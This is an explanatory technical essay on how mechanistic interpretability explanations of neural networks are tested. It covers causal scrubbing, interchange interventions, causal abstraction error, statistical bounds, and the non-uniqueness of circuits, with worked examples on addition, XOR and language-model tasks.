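Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) was an early attempt at a stricter test. If a hypothesis is right about what information an activation carries, then swapping in an activation with the same information from another input shouldn't affect the model's behaviour. Unlike interchange interventions, which often change the answer, causal scrubbing makes only swaps of this kind, and it makes as many at once as the hypothesis allows.

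The hypothesis consists of the network's graph, a smaller graph for the algorithm, and a list of which components correspond to which variables. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input and start at the output.
2. Take each component that feeds the current one and matters according to the hypothesis. Choose a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value as on the reference input. Compute the component's activation for that input by repeating steps 2 to 4 one level further back.
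3. For all the components that supposedly don't matter, use their activations from one randomly chosen input.
4. Compute the current component from this mixture of activations.
5. Do this for many reference inputs and compare the average score with the intact network's.

Suppose that, under the hypothesis, a network's answer to 27 + 64 depends on three components, which store the sum of the tens digits (8), the carry (1) and the ones digit of the answer (1). The test could take the first component's activation from 35 + 52, the second's from 38 + 15 and the third's from 40 + 11, and everything else from an arbitrary sum. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 91. The carry supposedly depends only on the ones digits, so when the test computes the carry component's activation for 38 + 15, it also replaces anything that component reads about the tens digits.

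Redwood Research tested the usual account of induction heads, in which they read the output of a previous-token head, on a small language model with two attention layers. This account recovered only 35% of the model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. The researchers then revised the hypothesis so that the induction head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. They also let its queries and values use the first layer's output at the current position, and made an exception for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%.

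That increase should be interpreted carefully, because a vaguer hypothesis allows fewer swaps and so passes more easily. At the extreme, a hypothesis in which every detail of the input matters allows no real swaps and recovers all of the performance. The same trade-off appeared in a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Redwood Research tested which checks three heads perform, together with claims about where those heads get their information. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the performance with only the claims about two of the heads, 84% with only the claim about the third, and 72% with both. The full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

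### What causal scrubbing can miss

The correspondence in causal scrubbing links components to variables but doesn't specify which activation represents which value. The test checks only whether the hypothesis sorts inputs into the right groups. A hypothesis that inverts the carry therefore passes, because it groups the same sums together. So does one that uses a property that always coincides with the real one in the data. The test also requires exact matches, so it can't swap two activations that are only close, or test a variable whose value never recurs in the dataset.

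Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested causal scrubbing on a known computation. They built a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order, $((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$, and tested hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. The correct hypothesis had an error of 0, as did the one that only swapped $x_0$ and $x_1$, which leaves every partial sum unchanged. The others had higher errors, which grew as more of the partial sums were wrong.

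A hypothesis with the wrong order of addition fails this test. Suppose the digits are 4, 9, 6 and 1, and the hypothesis is that the first adder combines the last two. The test may then replace the adder's value with its value on 2, 0, 3 and 4. Under the hypothesis, this should leave the total unchanged, because 6 + 1 and 3 + 4 are both 7. But the adder actually combines the first two digits, so its value changes from 13 to 2 and the total changes too.

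Scheurer and colleagues also found false hypotheses that pass because errors cancel. This mainly happens when the original network makes mistakes. Suppose an addition network has a component that adds a carry to half of all sums, regardless of their ones digits, so the network is right half the time. To test the false hypothesis that this component doesn't matter, we replace its activation with one from a random sum. This corrects some answers and makes as many others wrong, so the average score is unchanged even though the component determines the tens digit of every answer.

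In the discussion of the post, a reader suggested comparing the scores input by input before averaging, which would expose this case. Someone objected in reply that this would also penalise a hypothesis for leaving out random interference that doesn't affect average performance. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the average or each individual answer.

Leaving out a part that hurts the model's performance on the task can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. For example, a hypothesis that omits the negative name-movers in GPT-2 small may overestimate how much the other heads explain. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add the details that change the result most to the hypothesis, which would force the researcher to account for such parts.

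Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored the method, later described its core contribution as negative results about interpretability. The team stopped working on the subject a few months after publishing the method. Shlegeris suspected that few researchers adopted the test because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter noted that the test had confirmed accounts of some very small networks, including ones trained on modular arithmetic.

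### Comparing every step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose four axioms that include comparing the network's intermediate values with the algorithm's, which neither causal scrubbing nor IIA does. They treat the network as a chain of steps and the explanation as a program with the same number of steps. A function $\alpha_i$ maps the network's activations after step $i$ to the program's values, as $\tau$ does in causal abstraction. A second function, $\gamma_i$, turns the program's values into activations that the network can use.

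Let $N(x)$ be the network's output, $N_{\le i}(x)$ its activations after step $i$, and $N_{>i}$ its remaining steps. Let $p_i$ be step $i$ of the program and $P_{\le i}(x)$ the program's values after running its first $i$ steps by itself. For every step, each axiom requires an equality to hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ over the inputs.

| Axiom | What has to be equal |
|---|---|
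| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(N_{\le i}(x)) = p_i\big(\alpha_{i-1}(N_{\le i-1}(x))\big)$ |
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(N_{\le i}(x)) = P_{\le i}(x)$ |
| Component replaceability | $N(x) = N_{>i}\big(\gamma_i(p_i(\alpha_{i-1}(N_{\le i-1}(x))))\big)$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $N(x) = N_{>i}\big(\gamma_i(P_{\le i}(x))\big)$ |

Suppose a network is adding 27 and 64, and its step 2 computes the carry. To test component equivalence, a researcher reads the ones digits, 7 and 4, from the activations after step 1 and works out that there should be a carry. The test passes only if the activations after step 2 mean "carry". The inverted map from the start of this section fails this test on every input. For 27 + 64, for example, the program calculates $V = 0$ but the map gives $V = 1$. To test component replaceability, the researcher writes the activations for "carry" into the network and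 checks that it still answers 91.

The prefix versions run the program from the beginning instead of taking each step's inputs from the network. They are necessary because small errors can build up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step is 95% accurate when tested alone, but the whole program could be wrong on every input.

### The 2-SAT transformer

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", and the problem is to decide whether setting each variable to true or false can satisfy every clause. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right 99.76% of the time.

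According to the explanation, the first layer parses the text into clauses. The second layer then tests the formula on different assignments of true and false to its five variables, which have 32 possible assignments. Only 34 neurons in this layer matter for the answer, and all of them push towards "satisfiable". If any of them is strongly active, the model gives that answer, so the final step is close to an OR gate.

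Palumbo and colleagues compared two accounts of what makes these neurons active. In the simple account, each neuron has a list of assignments and turns on if at least one of them satisfies the formula. The other account uses decision trees, which can also represent cases where a satisfying assignment turns a neuron off. The table gives upper limits on the error rates at 95% confidence.

| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
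|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of the 34 neurons are on | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Keeping the model's answer after replacing the steps up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

A researcher who looked only at the answers would choose the simple lists, although they are clearly worse at predicting the neurons. Output tests can therefore favour the less accurate account of the intermediate steps. The first row is a strict test, since one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. With an 18.2% failure rate, the average error per neuron could be as low as about 0.5%.

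The results also depend on the two translation functions. To turn a neuron on, $\gamma$ sets its activation to 2, although $\alpha$ counts anything above 0.5 as on. Without this amplification, the replacement changed the model's answer on 13.5% of formulas with the simple lists and on 24.9% with the decision trees. A low replaceability error therefore shows that the network responds properly to the activations that $\gamma$ sets, which may be stronger than its usual ones.

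For the first layer, the clauses matched on every formula tested when order within a clause was ignored, so that "$x_0$ or $x_1$" counted as the same clause as "$x_1$ or $x_0$". When order counted, the error was 84.9%. Ignoring order is reasonable here because it doesn't affect whether a formula is satisfiable and has little effect on the second layer.

In a second case study, the result depended on which intermediate values counted as equal. Neel Nanda and others had earlier explained how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines. The program's second step never matched the network when Palumbo and colleagues rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place, but it always matched when they treated values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. The second definition ignores differences that don't affect later steps, but it also makes the check on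 intermediate steps much more like another check on the output.

### Disturbing the parts left out

The 2-SAT tests set each part that the program doesn't describe to a fixed value, either an average or zero, so they tried only one alternative value per part. A backup might have an effect only under an unusual combination of values.

Méloux and colleagues developed a measure that also tests omitted parts. They begin with Jonas and Kording's study of the MOS 6502 microprocessor, in which standard neuroscience methods failed to recover meaningful high-level properties despite full access to the chip. Interpretability researchers have similar access to neural networks and also often reach false conclusions. Méloux and colleagues argue that the field needs a reliable way to score a proposed explanation before it can search for good ones.

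Their measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), is the average amount by which an explanation violates the condition for causal abstraction. With $L$ for the network, $H$ for the algorithm, $\tau$ for the map between their states and $\omega$ for the map between interventions,

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,i}\Big[D\big(H_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x)),\; \tau(L_i(x))\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two sets of high-level values, which can include intermediate variables as well as the output. An error of 0 means the network and the algorithm agreed on these values in every test.

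The interventions $i$ can change several variables at once. In the top-down version of CAE, the researcher draws random values for some of the algorithm's variables and picks network activations that the map translates into those values. In the bottom-up version, the researcher changes the activations directly and translates the result. In both versions, the researcher also puts random values into the components that the explanation leaves out. Since these components supposedly have no effect, $\omega$ translates a change to them into no change in the algorithm.

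| Change during 27 + 64 | Matching change in the algorithm | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Set the carry component to 4 | Carry = 0 | 81 |
| Put random values into the omitted components | None | 91 |
| Do both | Carry = 0 | 81 |

If one of the omitted components is a backup for the carry, random values in it will sometimes change the answer in the last two rows and raise the error.

The random values in this test can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing. A nonzero error may then mean only that the network breaks down in that state. CAE also uses whatever map it is given, so a contrived map may still pass.

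### A benchmark with known explanations

Méloux and colleagues assembled ten systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known, to find out which measures can detect a false explanation. One is a circuit that adds two-bit numbers, described both by its wires and by its arithmetic. Another is a transistor circuit whose continuous voltages represent 0 and 1. The benchmark also includes the MOS 6502 microprocessor and a transformer, compiled with Tracr, that ranks the tokens in a sequence. The remaining systems come from physics, ecology and genetics.

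For each system, the researchers made false explanations by changing the description, the map or the system itself. One false description of the adder inverts the internal carry and then compensates for the inversion, as $V$ does in the addition example. They tested more than thirty measures, from simple comparisons of outputs to probes for high-level values in internal states. Measures based on causal abstraction best separated valid explanations from false ones.

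They then planted six errors designed to be hard to detect. In the table, $x$ is the input, $m$ is an intermediate variable, and $y$ is the output.

| Planted error | In the system | In the false explanation | IIA | CAE without omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | An omitted resource affects how many prey survive | Only the starting numbers of predators and prey matter | Missed | Missed | Caught |
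| Hidden backup | $y = m$ or ($a$ XOR $b$) | $y = m$, and $a$ and $b$ have no effect | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong intermediate value | $m = 2x$, $y = m + 3$ | $m = 3x$, $y = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$ | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| False link | $m = 2x + 1$, $y = 3x + 2$ | $m = 2x + 1$, $y = 1.5m + 0.5$ | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Unreached state | $m$ is only ever 0 or 2, and $y = 1$ if $m \ge 2$ | $y = 1$ if $m \ge 1$ | Caught | Caught | Caught |
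| Missing link | $m = 2x + 1$, $y = 1.5m + 0.5$ | $m = 2x + 1$, $y = 3x + 2$ | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Full CAE was the only kind of measure that caught all six. The example with the wrong intermediate value shows how it differs from IIA. IIA replaces $m$ in both the system and the explanation with the value each computes for another input $x'$. Both then output $y = 2x' + 3$, so IIA detects no mismatch. CAE sets $m$ to the same number in both. If $m$ is 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

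One fixed replacement may not be enough to reveal the hidden backup, which turns on only when $a$ and $b$ differ. Suppose both are normally 0. Setting both to 1 leaves their XOR at 0, so the backup stays off. The test has to change them independently to turn it on.

IIA's score of two out of six is about what one would expect, but the two errors it caught are surprising. A standard swap takes its values from ordinary runs, so it would never set $m$ to 1 in the unreached-state test, and IIA should miss that error. IIA should catch the missing link, because swapping $m$ changes $y$ in the system but not in the explanation. The results on these two tests probably reflect how the benchmark chooses its swaps, and another implementation of IIA might give different results.

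The test that full CAE passed is also easier than judging an explanation of a real network. Méloux and colleagues counted an error as caught if 100 scores for the false explanation differed significantly from 100 scores for the valid one. Someone studying a real network has no valid explanation to compare with and must decide whether a single score is low enough. For the wider benchmark, they used cut-offs of at most 0.10 for valid explanations and at least 0.15 for false ones, but they based these on the benchmark's own results.

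Testing the omitted parts makes no difference in most of the ten systems, because their explanations leave out nothing the test could disturb. The evidence that it helps comes mainly from the first two planted errors, which the researchers designed to be detectable only with this test. In the unreached-state test, disturbing the omitted parts made the error harder to detect, because it sometimes pushed the correctly described system into the same unusual region and raised its score.

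The MOS 6502 results don't solve Jonas and Kording's problem either. The benchmark compares simulations of the chip at the level of transistors, gates and instructions, but all three output the same registers as ordinary integers, so the map between them is trivial. CAE detects a planted fault, a register bit stuck at 0, which shows that it can check an existing description of the chip. Jonas and Kording were trying to discover such a description from measurements.

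A simulated gas gives better evidence that the size of CAE is meaningful. When the gas was thin, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.02. The researchers then replaced the temperature $T$ in the law with $T^{\alpha}$. The error was close to 0 at the correct value, $\alpha = 1$, and rose steadily on both sides, to about 0.7 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.42 at $\alpha = 1.5$.

### How many random tests are enough

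A random test finds an error only if it happens to trigger it. If a false explanation makes a wrong prediction in a fraction $p$ of tests, the probability that $n$ independent tests all miss the error is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one wrong prediction, this has to fall to 0.05, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If a description is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, it takes $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ random inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For small $p$ this is about $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. For example, an addition algorithm that carries only when the ones digits add up to more than 10 is wrong when they add up to exactly 10. This happens for 9 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so 32 random sums are enough.

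| Share of tests that trigger the error | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship with compiled transformers that rank the tokens in sequences of 2 to 15 tokens. Their false explanation ranks the first token highest whenever it is actually the smallest. If all the tokens are different, the first is the smallest with probability $1/\ell$ in a sequence of length $\ell$. They state that detection should take about $2.5\ell$ tests, but the formula gives a factor that varies with $\ell$ instead of a constant 2.5.

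| Length $\ell$ | Tests from the formula | Tests divided by $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 28.4 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 43.4 | 2.9 |

The factor of 2.5 is right for three tokens but too low for longer sequences, where it approaches 3. At length 15, $2.5\ell$ tests would find the error about 92% of the time. This doesn't affect the main result that the measured number of tests rose in proportion to the length. That number depends on how rare the error is, not on how many layers or neurons the transformer has.

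Méloux and colleagues also report that 30 interventions were enough to detect the false explanations of most systems. Thirty interventions have a 95% chance of revealing an error only if the error affects at least 9.5% of all possible interventions, so this result applies to fairly common errors.

If $n$ random tests find no error, the true error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Palumbo and colleagues used about 80,000 test formulas, and the first layer's clauses matched on all of them. Their upper limit for the error was 0.0000374, almost exactly 3/80,000.

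### Confidence bounds for repeated and targeted tests

Few explanations of trained networks are perfect, so researchers usually need to estimate an error rate instead of looking for a single failure. An ordinary confidence interval assumes they fixed the number of tests in advance. If a researcher instead checks the score after every hundred swaps and stops when it looks good, a lucky result becomes more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

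The simplest version starts from a standard interval for the average of $n$ scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. To allow for repeated checks, Asiaee divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among all possible stopping points. The check after $n$ tests gets

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

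These shares add up to $\delta$, so the probability that any of the intervals is wrong is at most $\delta$. Splitting $\delta$ this way widens the intervals. After 2,000 tests with $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.070 instead of 0.030.

A second version narrows the interval by treating the data as a series of bets. For each candidate average $m$, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the scores will not average $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the interval excludes every $m$ for which the gambler has reached 20 dollars. This works especially well when the scores vary little, and in Asiaee's experiments it usually cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

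One experiment used denoising to measure how much of GPT-2 small's indirect object behaviour a circuit can restore. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads restored between 96% and 97% on average. After 2,000 tests, the margin was 7 percentage points with the simple method and about half a point with betting. Establishing that the 13-head circuit restores at least 90% took 102 tests with betting and 1,875 with the simple method.

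These bounds are precise, but the score they bound is fairly lenient. A circuit of only three name-mover heads also passed the 90% threshold, after 110 tests, so passing doesn't show that a circuit contains every part that contributes. Asiaee also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides prompts where the circuit overshoots.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on the kinds of tests that have already failed, but this makes an explanation look worse than it is. Suppose one kind of swap makes up 10% of the intended tests and fails 40% of the time, while the others never fail, so the true failure rate is 4%. If a researcher uses this kind of swap in half of the tests, the observed rate will be about 20%. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the intended probability of that swap divided by the probability actually used. The swaps that sometimes fail get a weight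 of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the estimate returns to $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 4\%$.

The researcher always draws a share of the tests from the intended distribution to keep any single weight from becoming too large. If a share $\alpha$ of the tests is targeted, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$.

Targeting didn't reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's comparison, which used simplified versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. To show that a poor version had a fidelity below 70%, ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 tests, and sampling that adapted to earlier failures needed 118. To show that a better version had a fidelity of at least 90%, the medians were 1,217 and 3,800, respectively. There were only five runs of each, but the results give no reason to expect targeting to be faster. Targeting may still be useful for collecting examples of failures to study.

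A valid bound applies only to the tests the researcher chose to sample from. One simplified version of the digit classifier kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer. When each of these neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%.

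## When several descriptions pass the same test

Even if a description of a network passes thousands of tests, a different description might pass them too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle single out its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues asked whether the usual interpretability tests can single out one explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

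### Counting the explanations of one network

Their main example is a network that computes XOR perfectly, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They searched it in two ways. One search finds circuits first and then works out what their neurons compute. The other starts from an algorithm and looks for parts of the network that could represent its variables.

| What they counted | Test it had to pass | Number |
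|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Computes XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Gate readings of those circuits | Each neuron's activations match a logic gate on every input | 45,543 |
| Mappings of two given algorithms | Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% | 159 |

The circuits have an average of 535.8 gate readings each. The two given algorithms came from 56 possible formulas for XOR, and each had at least one perfect mapping.

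The paper adds the 45,543 gate readings to the 159 mappings, but the two counts come from tests of different strength. A gate reading only has to fit the activations on ordinary inputs, while a mapping also has to give the right output after every swap. An explanation that both searches found would also count twice.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The number of candidates also grows quickly with size, so this doesn't mean a larger share of them pass. But fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one gate reading.

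Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits, increased the number of gate readings, and had no significant effect on the mappings.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, which have three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. The problem therefore isn't limited to Boolean inputs, but the part they searched was hardly bigger than the XOR network.

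### Two algorithms for XOR

XOR can be computed as (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), meaning at least one input is on but not both. It can also be computed as (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B), meaning only A is on or only B is on. The two formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ.

| A, B | A OR B | A NAND B | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
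| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OR and NAND values are the same whether only A or only B is on. The "only A" and "only B" values tell those two cases apart, but they are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which OR and NAND distinguish.

A made-up network of the size that Méloux and colleagues used shows how both formulas can fit the same neurons. Its first layer passes on A and B and computes $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$, which is 1 only if both inputs are on. Its second layer uses two neurons:

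$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2A + B - 2c), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + B - 2c).$$

The output is $(h_1 + h_2 - 1)/2$.

| A, B | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If activations of 1 or more count as "on", $h_1$ is A OR B and $h_2$ is A NAND B. If only an activation of 2 counts as "on", $h_1$ is "only A" and $h_2$ is "only B". Both readings match the activations on every input and lead to the right answer, so tests of accuracy and consistency can't distinguish them. These choices multiply across neurons. Six neurons with three possible readings each would give 729 combinations, which helps explain how a tiny circuit can have hundreds of descriptions that pass the same test.

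An interchange intervention shows that neither reading is right. If we run the network on (0, 0) but take $h_1$ from (0, 1), both neurons have activation 1. The OR and NAND formula predicts 1, the other predicts 0, and the network outputs 0.5. If we instead run it on (0, 1) and take $h_1$ from (0, 0), the predictions are reversed, and the network outputs 0.5 again. Whether we round 0.5 up or down, each formula is wrong on one of the two swaps. The network adds two quantities with three levels each, and both readings leave out one of the levels.

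Swaps don't always settle the matter. In another network of the same size, the first layer computes "only A", "only B" and "both", which we can call $p$, $q$ and $r$. The second layer computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p - q - r), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - p - q),$$

and the answer is 1 if $1 - u - v$ is above 0.5. On ordinary inputs, $u = 0$ means A OR B, and $v = 0$ means A NAND B. If we swap $p$ or $q$, the answer is 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1, whatever $r$ is. If we swap $u$ or $v$, the answer is 1 exactly when both are 0. Both formulas therefore have an IIA of 100%, one in each layer.

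### Harmless plurality and real conflict

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The two formulas in the last example are incompatible by that definition. But the network computes $p$ and $q$ and then uses them to compute $u$ and $v$, so a fuller description would include both formulas.

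Redundant copies can also create an apparent conflict between descriptions, which interventions can resolve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network in which components A and B both copy an input $X$, and the output is A OR B, so a circuit with either one alone is faithful. Preferring the smaller circuit can't decide between the two, because they are the same size and exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged. But if $X$ is 0 and we set B to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only A predicts 0. Setting A to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only B in the same way, which leaves the circuit that contains both.

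Descriptions at different levels can also both be true. One researcher might say that an addition network computes a carry, and another that it has two gates for different kinds of carry. Two descriptions conflict when they give the same activations different roles, such as storing the carry and storing the answer's position on a circle of 100. Those two descriptions predict different answers after some swaps, so they can't both be right.

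The totals from the XOR network don't separate these cases, so they don't show how many of the explanations really contradict each other.

### Different circuits in language models

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but there are reasons to expect many circuits in them too. When a model has redundant paths, including OR gates, a search has to choose between them arbitrarily. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits that share few edges. A large network has so many subsets of edges that some very different ones produce nearly the same output, and a small difference doesn't matter if the right answer leads by a clear margin. The proof doesn't show how often a search finds such circuits.

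Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their task, the model copies from earlier in the text, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

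In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, pairs of circuits from different bands shared an average of 36.6% of their combined edges, while pairs from the same band shared 38.5%. Because these figures are so close, the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

The researchers then took the edges that appeared in all five conditions (the common core) and added the edges found in only one condition. These extra edges improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81–97% as much as in their own, which suggests that they weren't specialised. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuit.

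The common core contains most of the usual copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads. The circuits have the same description at that level, although their individual edges differ. But testing whole components can be misleading, because a test that keeps every output of the core's components also keeps edges that the search had discarded. In the largest model, keeping those edges raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points.

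The transfer results are good evidence because the same tests found a difference where one existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "use a memorised table". Ablation showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

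Their interchange interventions are weaker evidence. In all but the smallest model, replacing the activation for a rare word with one for a common word made the model output the common word at least 94% of the time, about the same rate as for swaps within a band. But most of these swaps were in the last few layers, where the activation may already contain the answer, and two different mechanisms could store their answers in the same form. Copying is also a task that one mechanism can handle, so the result might not hold for tasks that a model can solve in several ways. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar transfer results.

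Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a different conclusion about the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by varying the method instead of the inputs. Mahale combined different search objectives, ablation methods, scores and other settings, and obtained a circuit from each of 7,561 combinations. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges. The behaviour was mainly in early layers in about 48% of the circuits and mainly in late layers in 44%. Agreement between circuits on which sentences they got right was barely above chance.

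Many of these circuits aren't serious rivals. A third of them had only ten edges, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. Circuits with 95% accuracy make so few errors that low agreement beyond chance means only that they err on different sentences. Two imperfect copies of the same mechanism could do the same. The disagreement about location is harder to dismiss, because even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs pointed to different parts of the model.

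Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested small groups of neurons on two-step questions. In one question, the model has to produce the intermediate answer "Simba" internally before it can reach the final answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets by replacing their activations with those from the question's first step. In 28 cases across three models, replacing all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect.

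This was more common when the model was less confident. It occurred in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits and in 4 of the 13 above. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so two separate subsets needn't be two mechanisms. Each may supply enough of one shared signal to change the answer.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

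Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks have the same interpretation without first working out what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate the answer from samples:

1. Make several versions of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the interpretation.
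2. Check whether a version of the first network has activations closer to those of another version of itself than to those of the second network. Closeness means how well a linear function can predict one set of activations from the other.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both comparisons $n$ times.

If $s$ is the number of times a network is closer to its own version, the score is

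$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the networks are indistinguishable, each is closer to its own version about half the time. Then $s$ is about $n$, and congruity is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own version, $s$ is $2n$ and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count. Congruity was high between versions of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

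On the indirect object task, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between them. This fits earlier reports that the two families use different circuits. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could lower the score even if the algorithm were the same. Two of the GPT-2 and Pythia pairs scored higher than the rest, and it is unclear why. The method also needs a circuit to start from, because researchers have to know which components they can safely change. If several circuits are possible, the score may depend on which one they use.

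The answer also depends on the level of description. If the interpretation is the entire network, only that exact network implements it, but if it is just "gives the right answer", every accurate network does. The map between levels also needs limits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without them, almost any network fits any algorithm. Sun and Toneva show mathematically that very different activations imply different interpretations, within some margin of error. Similar activations are less informative when the interpretation is so abstract that very different networks could implement it.

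### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply to the uniqueness problem is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and recommend that researchers state what an explanation is for.

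The reply works only for uses that someone has tested. Both readings of $h_1$ and $h_2$ predict the answer on ordinary inputs, so either is good enough for that. They make opposite predictions about some edits to $h_1$, so neither is reliable for choosing an edit. *Dead Salmons* makes the related point that a realist, who believes that a network runs one true algorithm, still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

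Choosing the simplest explanation can help, but the result depends on what counts as simple. XOR can be written as (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), or as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). If NAND counts as one gate and NOT as a separate gate, the first formula has three gates and the second has five. If "A AND NOT B" also counts as one gate, both have three. Two identical copies of a circuit are equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

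Stricter tests are more promising. Swaps ruled out both readings of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and intervening on single components identified the redundant pair. In the network where both formulas had an IIA of 100%, disturbing the parts that each formula omits would show that neither is complete. Conversely, *Dead Salmons* notes that if some explanation answers every question correctly, removing questions can't reduce the number of explanations that do so. But nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the remaining explanations in a large model.

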